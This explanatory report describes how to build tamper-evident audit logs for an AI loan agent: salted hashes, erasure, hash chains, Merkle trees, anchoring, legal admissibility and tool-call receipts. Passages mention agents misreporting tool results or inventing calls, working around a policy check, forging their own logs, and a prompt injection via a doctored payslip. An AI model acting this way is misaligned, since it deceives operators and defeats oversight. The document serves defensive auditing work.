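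A hash hides a long, unpredictable document well, but a short one is easy to guess. Someone who has the hash of an applicant's date of birth can hash every possible date and look for a match. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so a laptop computing ten million hashes a second can try them all in less than four milliseconds. The same laptop could try all one billion nine-digit numbers, enough to cover many countries' identity numbers, in 100 seconds.

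Longer records can be just as easy to guess if most of their content is predictable. An attacker who knows the format of the payslip record above might try every whole-number income below 10,000 with each of 12 month-end dates, which makes 120,000 combinations. Canonicalization helps the attacker because each combination has only one spelling to try. A full request to the model is longer, but an employee who knows the lender's standard instructions may have only a few values left to guess.

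The remedy is a *salted commitment*. The lender generates a long random number *r*, called a salt, joins it to the content *x*, and hashes the two together:

C = H(r || x)

Here H is SHA-256 and || joins two byte strings. The record contains C. If the salt *r* is 256 bits long, an attacker would have to search about 10^77 salts for each guess at the content, which no computer can do. To prove what it committed to, the lender reveals *r* and *x*, and the lawyer recomputes C. The lender cannot find another payslip and salt that give the same C without breaking SHA-256. All salts should have the same length, so that nobody can dispute where the salt ends and the content begins.

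The salt must stay secret here, unlike the salts that websites usually store beside hashed passwords, because anyone who has both *r* and C can go back to trying dates of birth. The lender should keep *r* with the protected content, away from the record it shares. It also has to keep *r* for as long as it keeps the content, because without *r* nobody can show that a payslip matches C. Giving the applicant a copy of *r* for their payslip would let them check the record even if the lender lost its files.

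Each item needs a fresh salt. Without one, identical payslips would have identical hashes, and an outsider could tell that two records concerned the same document. Chueayen instead suggests a *keyed hash*, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, but he notes that outsiders could no longer reproduce the hash on their own. If the lender used the same key for every record and gave it to the lawyer to check one payslip, the lawyer could use it to guess the contents of all the others.

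### Showing an auditor three events out of a thousand

An auditor may need to read only a few entries, and the others may concern other customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content with its own key and derive all the keys from a single master secret. They use a one-way function called HKDF, which turns a secret and a label into a new key. Writing *t* for a batch of events and *i* for one event in it, the system computes

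K_t = HKDF(master, t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i)

The operator gives the auditor three event keys. The auditor decrypts those three events, hashes the results and compares them with the hashes in the log. Because HKDF is one-way, the auditor cannot use these keys to calculate the batch key or the other 997 event keys.

The design leaves each event's tool name and time unencrypted, so the auditor can choose which three events to open. If the operator chose instead, it could avoid the damaging ones. The unencrypted fields could also show an outsider with access to the log when the lender queried the credit bureau.

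The protection fails if someone obtains a higher-level key. With batches of 100 events, the size the researchers used to estimate costs, a batch key opens all 100 events and the master secret opens the full thousand. A court order for one batch key would expose many customers who have nothing to do with the case. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their scheme works for cooperative audits but not when someone can compel full disclosure.

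### Hashes and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in many cases lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data. An audit trail is meant to be permanent, so it matters whether a hash of someone's payslip is itself personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, generally treats a hash of personal data as personal data. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form in July, say this applies even to a salted or keyed hash. The EDPB also considers a plain hash generally insufficient to protect confidentiality on a public blockchain. The guidelines address blockchains, but their reasoning about hashes also makes sense for other logs that are hard to edit.

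The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) say that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, if the second has at most an insignificant chance of identifying the person. The lender holds the payslip and the salt, so the hash is personal data for the lender. A company that independently stores only the hash might be able to treat it as anonymous. If that company works on the lender's behalf, however, the draft applies the lender's perspective to both, so the hash is personal data for the company too.

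The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final blockchain guidelines for not clarifying when hashing might amount to anonymisation. Until that is clearer, it is safer to treat every hash of personal data as personal data.

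The lender can respond to an erasure request without removing the hash from its log, but it has to delete the right things:

| What the lender deletes | What remains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | Hash and salt | Anyone with the salt can still guess short content |
| Salt only | Hash and content | Nobody can verify the content, but the lender still has it |
| Encryption key only | Hash, salt and encrypted content | Nobody can read the content while the encryption holds, but anyone with the salt can still guess it |
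| Content and salt | Hash | Nobody can practically link the hash to the person |

The last option comes closest to erasure. The EDPB agrees that deleting the salt should make a hash unlinkable to the original data, provided the salt was well chosen and never leaked, and nobody has broken the hash function. The lender must also delete any other details in the log that identify the applicant, such as a name or customer number. Nobody can then learn anything about the applicant from the remaining hash, but it can still help verify the rest of the log.

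Deleting an encryption key is useful when copies of a file are in backups that are hard to edit. The EDPB still regards encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail if the data stays on a blockchain indefinitely. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log also holds a hash of the unencrypted content. Unless that content includes a secret random value, someone could still test guesses about it against the hash after the key was deleted.

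Deriving each event's key from a master secret also makes it hard to erase a single event. If the lender deletes that event's key, it can recreate the key from the master secret, so the data is still recoverable. Deleting the master secret would make every other customer's events unreadable too. A lender that plans to erase data by deleting keys therefore needs an independent random key for each event. At 32 bytes each, a thousand keys take up only 32 kilobytes, but the lender has to protect and back up a thousand secrets instead of one.

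Once the lender has deleted the payslip and its salt, the applicant also can no longer use the lender's record to prove that the refusal relied on an old document. Anyone who may challenge a decision needs copies of the content and the salts before asking the lender to erase them.

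## Chaining, signing and anchoring the log

A matching hash proves little if someone has replaced the stored hash as well as the file. An employee who wanted to hide the lender's mistake could swap the January payslip for a forged one dated August and write the forgery's hash into the decision record.

The log therefore needs its own protection. Someone might edit, delete or reorder entries. The operator might also create a *fork*, keeping two versions of the log and showing one to the applicant's lawyer and the other to the regulator. Cryptographers worked out most of the defences in the 1990s, and an operator needs to combine several of them.

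### The hash chain

An inventor's laboratory notebook traditionally has numbered, sewn-in pages, so that nobody can insert a backdated entry without leaving a trace. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a digital equivalent, in which a service would issue dated certificates for documents and include part of each certificate in the next one.

A *hash chain* does the same for a log. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

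p_i = H(e_{i−1})

Here e_i is entry number i, p_i is a field inside that entry, and H is SHA-256.

Suppose entry 1 of the lender's log is the bureau's reply, entry 2 is the agent's recommendation, entry 3 is loan officer Weber's approval, and entry 4 is the refusal letter. If someone edits the recommendation, its hash stops matching the one stored in the approval. Deleting the recommendation or moving it after the approval breaks the same link. Anyone with a copy of the log can find the break by recomputing the hashes.

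The letter is still unprotected, because no later entry contains its hash. Sahu (2026) points out in the Internet-Draft *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that someone can remove any number of entries from the end of a chain, and the shorter chain will still pass every check. To detect the removal, a reader needs a record of the entry count and the latest hash, stored separately from the log.

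Agents often run several tool calls at once. If two results arrive together and both link to the same earlier entry, the chain splits even though nobody has tampered with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by passing all results through a single writer. It can also label calls that ran at the same time, so a reader does not mistake their order in the log for cause and effect.

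A more serious weakness is that computing a hash requires no secret. The dishonest employee can edit the recommendation, put its new hash in the approval, put the approval's new hash in the letter, and update every later entry in the same way. A laptop could rebuild a million entries in about a minute, and every link in the new chain would be valid.

Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only way to cheat their service was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Their service had many customers who kept their own certificates, so a challenger could ask one customer after another for theirs. But in a private log, the lender holds every link and can replace them all.

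### Signing the entries

If the recording software signs each entry, a database administrator who can write to the log but does not have the private key can no longer rebuild the chain. In Sahu's format, the signature covers the previous entry's hash, so each signature commits the signer to the whole log up to that point.

Sahu acknowledges that anyone with the key can still re-sign an edited history from any point onwards, or sign a well-formed log of events that never happened. An agent with access to the key could therefore forge its own record, so Sahu gives the key to separate software that runs beside the agent and enforces its permissions. This protects the log from the agent, but the lender could still falsify it because it runs both the agent and the software.

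The reader also needs the right public key. Otherwise, the employee could rebuild the log, sign it with a new private key and hand over the matching public key, and every signature would be valid. Sahu therefore requires readers to get the public key through a channel independent of the log.

An intruder who takes over the recording machine may get its key too. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published in 1998, limited the damage by having the machine change its key after every entry. It starts with a secret, A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing entry j, it computes the next key and permanently deletes the old one:

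A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

The machine uses the key A_j to compute a *message authentication code* for entry j. This works like a signature, except that the same secret creates and checks it. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only A_501 and cannot reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys, so they cannot forge entries 1 to 500. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property *forward integrity* in a 1997 report. The trusted machine has A_0 and can recreate every key to check the log.

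The intruder can still delete old entries, although the trusted machine will detect the deletion when the two machines next communicate. According to Schneier and Kelsey, no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Changing keys is also little use against a dishonest operator, who could copy A_0 on the first day and recreate every later key.

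### The Merkle tree

Proving one entry in a chain to an outsider can require disclosing many others. To connect Weber's approval to a trusted hash at the end of a million-entry log, the lender might have to supply every entry in between, most of them about other customers.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced the work from about N steps to about log₂ N. They used a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The best-known modern use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two steps of the calculation:

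leaf: L_i = H(0x00 || e_i)

node: N = H(0x01 || left || right)

The software hashes each log entry into a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, the *root*, remains. An extra byte at the front of each input marks it as either a log entry or a pair of hashes. Without that byte, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a log entry.

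With eight entries, the tree has three levels above the leaves:

```
                  root
             /            \
         N1-4              N5-8
        /    \            /    \
     N1-2    N3-4      N5-6    N7-8
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4    L5  L6  L7  L8
```

Weber's approval is entry 3. To prove that it is in the log, the lender gives the lawyer the approval and three other hashes: L4, N1-2 and N5-8. The lawyer then computes

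L3 = H(0x00 || e_3)

N3-4 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)

N1-4 = H(0x01 || N1-2 || N3-4)

root = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-8)

and compares the result with a root from a source the lawyer trusts. The three hashes take up 96 bytes, at 32 bytes each. Every doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and they take up 640 bytes. The lawyer does not see any of the other entries.

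A tree also lets a returning reader check that the lender has only added entries to the log. Suppose the regulator visited when the log had four entries and saved its root, N1-4. Once the log has eight entries, the regulator needs only N5-8 to compute the new root from the saved one. If the lender has edited any of the first four entries since the visit, the result will not match the lender's new root. Laurie and colleagues call this a *consistency proof*. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

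The Flight Recorder builds a separate tree for each batch of events, usually 100, and chains the roots:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1})

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_t is the value the recorder sends outside. For the first batch, 32 zero bytes take the place of the previous root. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value of R no longer follows from the one before the gap. But the lender can rebuild trees and batch roots as easily as a simple chain, so the trees and roots protect the log only once someone else has a copy of a root.

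### Anchoring the root

*Anchoring* a log means placing its latest hash with a party or in a medium that the log's owner does not control. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places would keep copies. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used this approach since 1995 and has printed its hashes in The New York Times.

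Suppose the refusal is in batch 57 and the lender anchors R_57 at 10:30 on 14 September. Editing, deleting or reordering anything in that batch or an earlier one would give an R_57 that doesn't match the anchored one. The anchor can also expose a fork, which the chain, signatures and tree cannot do on their own. The lawyer's and regulator's versions of the log may both be intact chains with valid signatures, but only one can match the anchored R_57.

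The anchor sets the latest time at which each entry could have been written. As Brömme notes, this is not necessarily when the event happened. The "10:14" beside Weber's approval comes from the lender's own clock, and the lender could have written the entry at 10:29, but not in October, after the applicant's lawyer called.

Anchors differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust. With write-once storage, the reader has to trust whoever controls the device. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for internal audit. An outsider has less reason to trust this setup, because a lender could keep a second write-once disc with a different history on it.

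A *time-stamping authority* signs a hash together with the date and time. This time stamp is good evidence against backdating, provided the reader trusts the authority to protect its key and give the correct time. It is weak evidence against a fork prepared in advance, because the authority does not know whether the lender has another version of the log. The lender could get stamps for two rival roots on the same day and later produce whichever suited it.

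Haber and Stornetta also wanted to avoid relying on one authority. In their second scheme, the document's hash determines which other customers must sign. If half the customers were dishonest and the scheme required 40 signatures, a forger would need to try about 2^40 (a trillion) versions of the document to find one that selected only accomplices.

A *transparency log* can similarly have outside witnesses sign its roots. Laurie and colleagues admit that a dishonest log could show different views to different people, so a reader of a Certificate Transparency log has to trust it. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, says newer logs have stronger protection against this. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, each witness stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. The reader accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With five witnesses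 and a minimum of three signatures, readers could accept two conflicting roots only if at least one witness had signed both.

The reader and the regulator have to rely on overlapping groups of witnesses, or the lender could show each group a different log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that witnesses don't check whether entries are true. They would therefore sign the root of a log containing the stale payslip.

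With a public blockchain, the reader trusts the network to keep running and not to reverse old transactions. The reader must also know which blockchain account belongs to the lender, because a lender with two accounts could anchor two logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they argue that this is the only option they compared that requires no earlier agreement about whom to trust. If one account anchors two roots for the same batch, they treat the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misconduct.

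| Anchor | Whom or what the reader must trust | Does it expose a fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the device | Only if the operator cannot keep a second device |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Not if the operator had both versions stamped |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Yes, if readers rely on overlapping witnesses |
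| Public blockchain | The network | Yes, if readers know the operator's account |

All four depend on the operator anchoring on time. If a lender waits a week to anchor, it can rewrite the log during that week. Someone outside the lender should therefore check that anchors arrive on schedule.

Anchors and signatures also become less reliable over time. Someone may steal a key, computers may become fast enough to break it, or researchers may find a flaw in the method. Bayer and colleagues showed that an operator can renew old evidence by getting a new time stamp with a stronger method before the old one fails. The new stamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed stamping the certificate alone, which fails if someone learns to make two documents with the same hash. For a 30-year mortgage, a lender should probably plan to renew the evidence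 at least once.

### Testing the Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations of their recorder, adding one layer at a time. They used artificial streams of agent events and repeated the speed tests 30 times. To test detection, they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The times below are medians, in microseconds (millionths of a second).

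| Configuration | Time per event | Bytes per event | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding the eight-field schema, in CBOR | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Adding Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
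| Adding a blockchain anchor | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes more than a plain log. A 0.4-second credit bureau query takes more than 8,000 times as long as recording it. About one event in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background.

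The researchers also replayed five real traces from SWE-agent, a coding agent. The plain log took 2.4 microseconds, and the full system added about 14 more. These traces contained only 38 events, with no approvals or delegated tasks, and the researchers used them only to measure overhead.

The hash chain's detection rate was 90% because it missed the edit to the final entry, one of the ten positions tested, so the figure does not mean that it misses a tenth of edits in general. The attacker in these tests cannot have rebuilt the chain after changing an entry, because a rebuilt chain would have passed. The first three attacks therefore resemble those of an intruder with limited access or little skill. The fork test is closest to a lender rewriting its own log, and only the anchored version detected the fork.

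The researchers estimated the cost of anchoring by sending 100 anchors to a blockchain test network, measuring the computation each one used, and assuming typical fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If each loan decision produced 20 events, the $2.30 would cover 5,000 decisions.

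Smaller batches cost more but leave recent entries unprotected for less time. At one event per second, a batch of 10 closes after 10 seconds with a layer-2 cost of $22.95, while a batch of 1,000 closes after about 17 minutes with a cost of 23 cents. An agent that produced one event a minute would leave a batch of 100 open for 100 minutes, so a lender should also close batches after a fixed time.

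Bindschaedler and colleagues show that blockchain anchoring can be cheap, but not that it is better value than a time-stamping authority or a transparency log, which they did not test. They say either one may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

None of these layers can guarantee that entries are genuine if they were written after an attacker took control of the recording machine. Schneier and Kelsey note that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. The Flight Recorder would chain, batch and anchor the false entries like any others. The attacker could also rewrite entries not yet anchored, unless a copy existed elsewhere.

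A dishonest operator has that control from the start. The lender could record at 10:14 that Weber examined the payslip's date, although Weber never opened the file, and anchor the false entry at 10:30. The anchor would still stop the lender from changing its account in October, which is useful because at 10:30 the lender would not yet know which refusals applicants would contest.

### Hashes and time stamps in court

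Before a US federal court admits a log as evidence, the lender must *authenticate* it by showing that it is what the lender says it is. Under Rule 902(13) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a record "generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result" needs no outside evidence of authenticity if a qualified person certifies it and the lender notifies the other side. According to Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, the rule combines an older test for accurate systems with the procedure for certifying business records.

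Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file if a qualified person certifies a "process of digital identification". In practice, this usually means the copy and the original have the same hash, according to JD Supra. The lender could use the rule for the stored payslip without paying a forensic expert to testify at the trial.

Neither rule requires a hash chain or an anchor, so a court could admit an ordinary log with a proper certificate. But the person who signs the certificate may well work for the lender. If the applicant's lawyer argues that the lender rewrote the log, an outside anchor would be much better evidence than an employee's assurance.

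Authentication also leaves other objections open, including hearsay and relevance, according to *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)*. If Weber wrote that the payslip was current, the lawyer might object to that note as hearsay even though every hash matched. The lender would then need a hearsay exception, such as the one for routine business records.

Article 41 of the EU's regulation on electronic identification, *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, bars courts from rejecting a time stamp solely because it is electronic or does not meet the EU's highest standard. If a stamp does meet that standard, it is called *qualified*, and the court presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the stamped data has not changed, unless the other side proves otherwise. The United Kingdom kept both provisions after leaving the EU.

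Article 42 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) requires a qualified electronic time stamp to bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes, use an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and carry an advanced electronic signature or seal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) adds rules on how providers bind the time and how accurate their clocks must be.

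The presumption covers only the data the provider stamped. If the lender had R_57 stamped at 10:30, the court would presume that R_57 existed then. The lender would still need a Merkle proof to connect Weber's approval to R_57, and possibly an expert to explain the proof.

These rules weaken the argument for blockchains in European disputes. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that a time-stamping authority works only when both sides have agreed to trust it, but a qualified stamp has the same legal standing whether or not the applicant has heard of the provider.

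A 2024 amendment created a similar status for *qualified electronic ledgers*, whose records courts presume to be intact and in the correct order. According to *Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024), one or more approved providers must create and manage such a ledger. A public blockchain that anyone can join has no such manager, so a lender that anchors its log there probably cannot rely on the presumption. A court could still admit the anchor as evidence, but the lender would have to convince the court that the blockchain is reliable.

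## Recording tool calls

The loan agent received the bureau's figure of 1,450 through a tool call. If the log entry for that call is incomplete or false, chaining and anchoring will only preserve the error. The lender has to decide what the entry should contain and which software or company should write it.

### One query from request to result

A language model cannot query a credit bureau by itself. It produces text in a set format that names a tool and its arguments. The *runtime*, the ordinary software that runs the agent, then makes the call and returns the result to the model. The loan agent's query passes through five steps:

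| Step | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model requests a credit report on the applicant | Tool name, proposed arguments, and an identifier for the tool call |
| 2 | The runtime checks whether the agent may make the query | The rule, its version, and the answer: allow, deny or refer to a person |
| 3 | The runtime sends the query | The exact arguments sent, the tool's version, the time, and an identifier for the message |
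| 4 | The bureau replies | The full reply or the error, the time, and the message identifier |
| 5 | The runtime gives the result to the model | The exact text the model received, and the tool call's identifier |

The identifiers link each reply to its query. Without them, an investigator could not tell which of two simultaneous replies belonged to which applicant. The identifier in the model's request usually differs from the one in the message to the bureau, so the runtime should log both together.

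Retries complicate the logging of tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. If the connection breaks during a reply, the agent's software has to resend the request under a new identifier, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). One request from the model can therefore lead to two queries at the bureau, and the log must record both.

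A timeout means only that the runtime received no answer in time. The bureau may still have processed the query, just as a payment that timed out may have gone through, so the log should record the outcome as unknown, not failed.

The runtime should write one entry before it sends the query and another when the reply arrives. If it wrote only the second, a crash before that entry would leave no record of a query the bureau had answered. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit start and end markers because an auditor otherwise cannot tell a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

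Blocked attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contained only the sent email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked around the policy.

They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that is never recorded, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Suppose the lender allows credit queries only about people who have applied for a loan. If the log omits the arguments of each query, nobody can tell from it whether the agent obeyed.

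### The model's account of a call

An agent could write "the bureau reports monthly debts of 1,450" even if it never queried the bureau, or if the bureau's reply said 1,540. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) lists both among the common errors of AI agents, along with presenting an inference as a tool's output. The lender therefore cannot use the agent's summary as its record of what happened.

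The model's request in step 1 is better evidence than its final answer. But the runtime may block or change the query before sending it, so an investigator also needs the message from step 3.

The result can also change before it reaches the model. Suppose the bureau's reply marks one debt as disputed, and the runtime shortens the reply. An investigator would need both the full reply and the shortened text to tell whether the model disregarded the dispute or never received it.

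### OpenTelemetry and the Model Context Protocol

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its record of a single operation is called a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a span for running a tool, with these fields:

| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the call fails |
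| Tool name | Recommended |
| Call identifier, tool description and tool type | Recommended if available |
| Arguments and result | Off unless the developer turns them on |

With the default settings, the lender's trace would show that the agent requested a credit report, but not whose report it was or that the answer was 1,450. The format also has no standard field for the permission check or the tool's version.

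By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record the content of AI requests and answers because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems that handle such data, OpenTelemetry's documentation recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. This fits well with keeping a salted hash in the log and the payslip in protected storage. However, the documentation still lists a common format for those references as future work.

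Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save space. A sample is usually enough to find a slow database, but the lender cannot know in advance which refusals applicants will contest, so it would have to keep every trace from a loan decision.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still in development and have moved to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the move took place in June 2026, and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Field names may change, so the lender should record which version of the conventions it used.

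MCP's own logging feature let a tool's server send log messages to the agent's software, but it was never suitable as an audit trail. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows servers to send these messages only when a request enables them, and it prohibits personal information in them, so they could not have included the applicant's debts.

The project deprecated the feature in its 28 July 2026 release. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. The project recommends OpenTelemetry instead or, for tools that run on the same machine, the error stream that programs already use for diagnostic messages.

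Other changes in the same release are more useful to auditors. The agent's software should now identify itself in every request, and the server should do so in every result. Requests sent over the web must name the tool in a header, so a gateway can record which tool the agent called without reading the message body. The gateway still has to read the body to record the arguments.

A Model Context Protocol proposal describes how a request can carry OpenTelemetry's trace identifier. If the bureau stores that identifier, the two companies can match their entries for the same query.

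None of this records which version of the tool was used, because a server can change a tool's description or behaviour while keeping its name. With each call, the lender could store a hash of the tool definition that the model received (the name, description and list of arguments). OpenTelemetry has an optional field for the full definitions but advises against filling it by default because they can be large. A hash takes only 32 bytes. Comparing hashes would reveal a change to the description but not to the server's hidden code.

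### Who writes the entry

The lender can record the query in four places, which differ in who could falsify an entry and which calls might go unrecorded:

| Recorder | Who could falsify an entry | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent itself, or anyone who controls it | Anything the agent leaves out |
| The runtime | The operator, or an intruder in the runtime | Calls made outside the runtime, for example by a vendor's agent |
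| A proxy in front of the tool | Whoever runs the proxy, usually the operator | Calls that take another route, and what the model originally asked for |
| The service called | The service | Blocked calls, calls to other services, and everything inside the agent |

Letting an agent write its own log is the weakest way to record tool calls. In an attack called *prompt injection*, a document contains hidden instructions that the model can follow as if they came from the lender. For example, a doctored payslip could make the agent look up the wrong person and then log a normal query.

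When the runtime records tool calls, the model can't tamper with the entries unless it has access to the log or its signing key, but the lender still could.

A *proxy* is a separate program that passes messages between the agent and the tool. It can keep accurate records even if an intruder takes over the runtime, but only of the calls that pass through it. The lender should therefore give the bureau password only to the proxy, so that the agent cannot reach the bureau any other way.

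Permission checks can miss tool calls even in working products. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) examined a product that prepares quarterly reports for investors. Its permission check ran only when the system authorised a task, so tool calls inside a fixed procedure never reached it. A lender that relied on such a check to create log entries would have none for those calls.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for a recording proxy, includes a plan to test for such gaps. The test restarts the proxy and interrupts the service that decides permissions, then compares the calls that reached the tool with those in the log. The target is to log 100% of these calls, and the plan treats any missing call as a defect. Lenders could run the same test on a proxy they buy.

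The service is the only recorder in the table that may be independent of the lender, depending on who runs it. If the lender operates an MCP server that forwards queries to the bureau, a receipt signed by that server still comes from the lender, so the bureau itself would have to sign for the receipt to be independent. Even then, the bureau's record could not replace the runtime's, because it would omit any query that the lender's software blocked.

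### Receipts signed by the runtime

Basu uses receipts to catch an agent's false statements before they reach the user. The runtime makes each tool call and creates a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, the time and the duration. It also extracts important facts from the output, such as names and prices. For the bureau query, these would include the debts of 1,450.

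The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. The system instructs it to cite the matching receipt for each factual statement and to label the statement as, for example, a direct tool result, an inference or a claim that a search found nothing. Software then compares the statements with the receipts. If the agent wrote that the bureau reported 1,540 but the receipt showed a different figure, the software would flag the mismatch.

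Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, 200 of each type.

| Type of error | How it might look in the loan case | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The agent cites a bureau query that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | The agent reports no debts, but the bureau listed some | 91.3% |
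| Wrong fact | The agent gives 1,540 instead of 1,450 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | The agent reports two debts instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | The agent attributes its own view of the applicant to the bureau | 82.3% |
| Invented source | The agent cites a web page it never opened | 78.4% |

The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%. The two figures should match, because each type had the same number of cases. Both are well above the 68% for the next-best method, a classifier trained on features of the responses. The false alarm rate was 4%, and the check added about 12 milliseconds per response.

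The system missed almost 6% of the invented calls that cited a nonexistent receipt, although a lookup should catch all of them. Connecting ordinary sentences to receipts may be harder. Models supplied the requested labels in only 85% to 92% of responses, depending on the model, and the system treats an unlabelled response as having no supporting evidence. Basu also acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

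Statements in responses that the system rated "Fully Verified", its highest trust category, were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the errors came from tools that returned wrong data. The loan agent's statement that the payslip showed an income of 3,200 would pass because it matches the document-reading tool's output. The system does not check whether the agent reasoned correctly from that figure.

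These receipts are much less useful to the applicant's lawyer because they carry message authentication codes. The lawyer would need the lender's secret key to check a receipt, and the lender could have used the same key to forge it. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes similar receipts with public-key signatures, which an outsider can check.

According to Basu's paper, changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change the count or the extracted facts without detection. Signing every field would fix this.

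### Receipts signed by the service

Figuera's receipts, which the service signs, are part of Sello, a protocol for an agent's owner who does not fully trust the operator. If the lender owns the loan agent but a software vendor runs it, the lender could use Sello to check the vendor's account of the agent's actions against receipts from the bureau.

It has four defining properties:

- The service signs each receipt with a key that neither the agent nor the operator holds.
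- The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it.
- The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public Merkle log, and independent witnesses sign the log's root.
- The owner finds and checks the receipts without help from the operator.

Sello puts the owner's public key inside the *authorisation token*, the signed credential that the agent presents to gain access. The bureau uses this key for encryption. If the agent supplied the key separately, an attacker could substitute another one, but changing the key inside the token would invalidate the token's signature.

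After answering the query, the bureau encrypts the receipt, signs the encrypted version and sends it to the log, labelled with a hash of the token. The lender later computes the same hash and searches the log for it. For each receipt it finds, the lender checks the log's proof and the bureau's signature, then decrypts the contents. It can then compare the hashes inside with the query and reply recorded in the vendor's log.

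Sello's threat model assumes an attacker who may control the agent, the operator's servers, the network path and all the operator's monitoring. The attacker can also read the whole public log and add entries to it, but does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. The model also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. If every service colludes with the operator, Sello cannot detect what they fabricate together.

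Figuera also considers a stolen service key. A thief could put any date on a forged receipt, so Sello compares the key's revocation date with the time the log accepted the receipt. Receipts accepted before the revocation date remain valid, and later ones fail. A forgery that enters the log between the theft and the revocation date still passes.

An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, so the owner cannot tell whether it is idle or acting elsewhere. A service can also issue a second receipt for an old event. The owner's software merges receipts only if they match in every important field and fall in the same second, so a duplicate with a later time stays separate.

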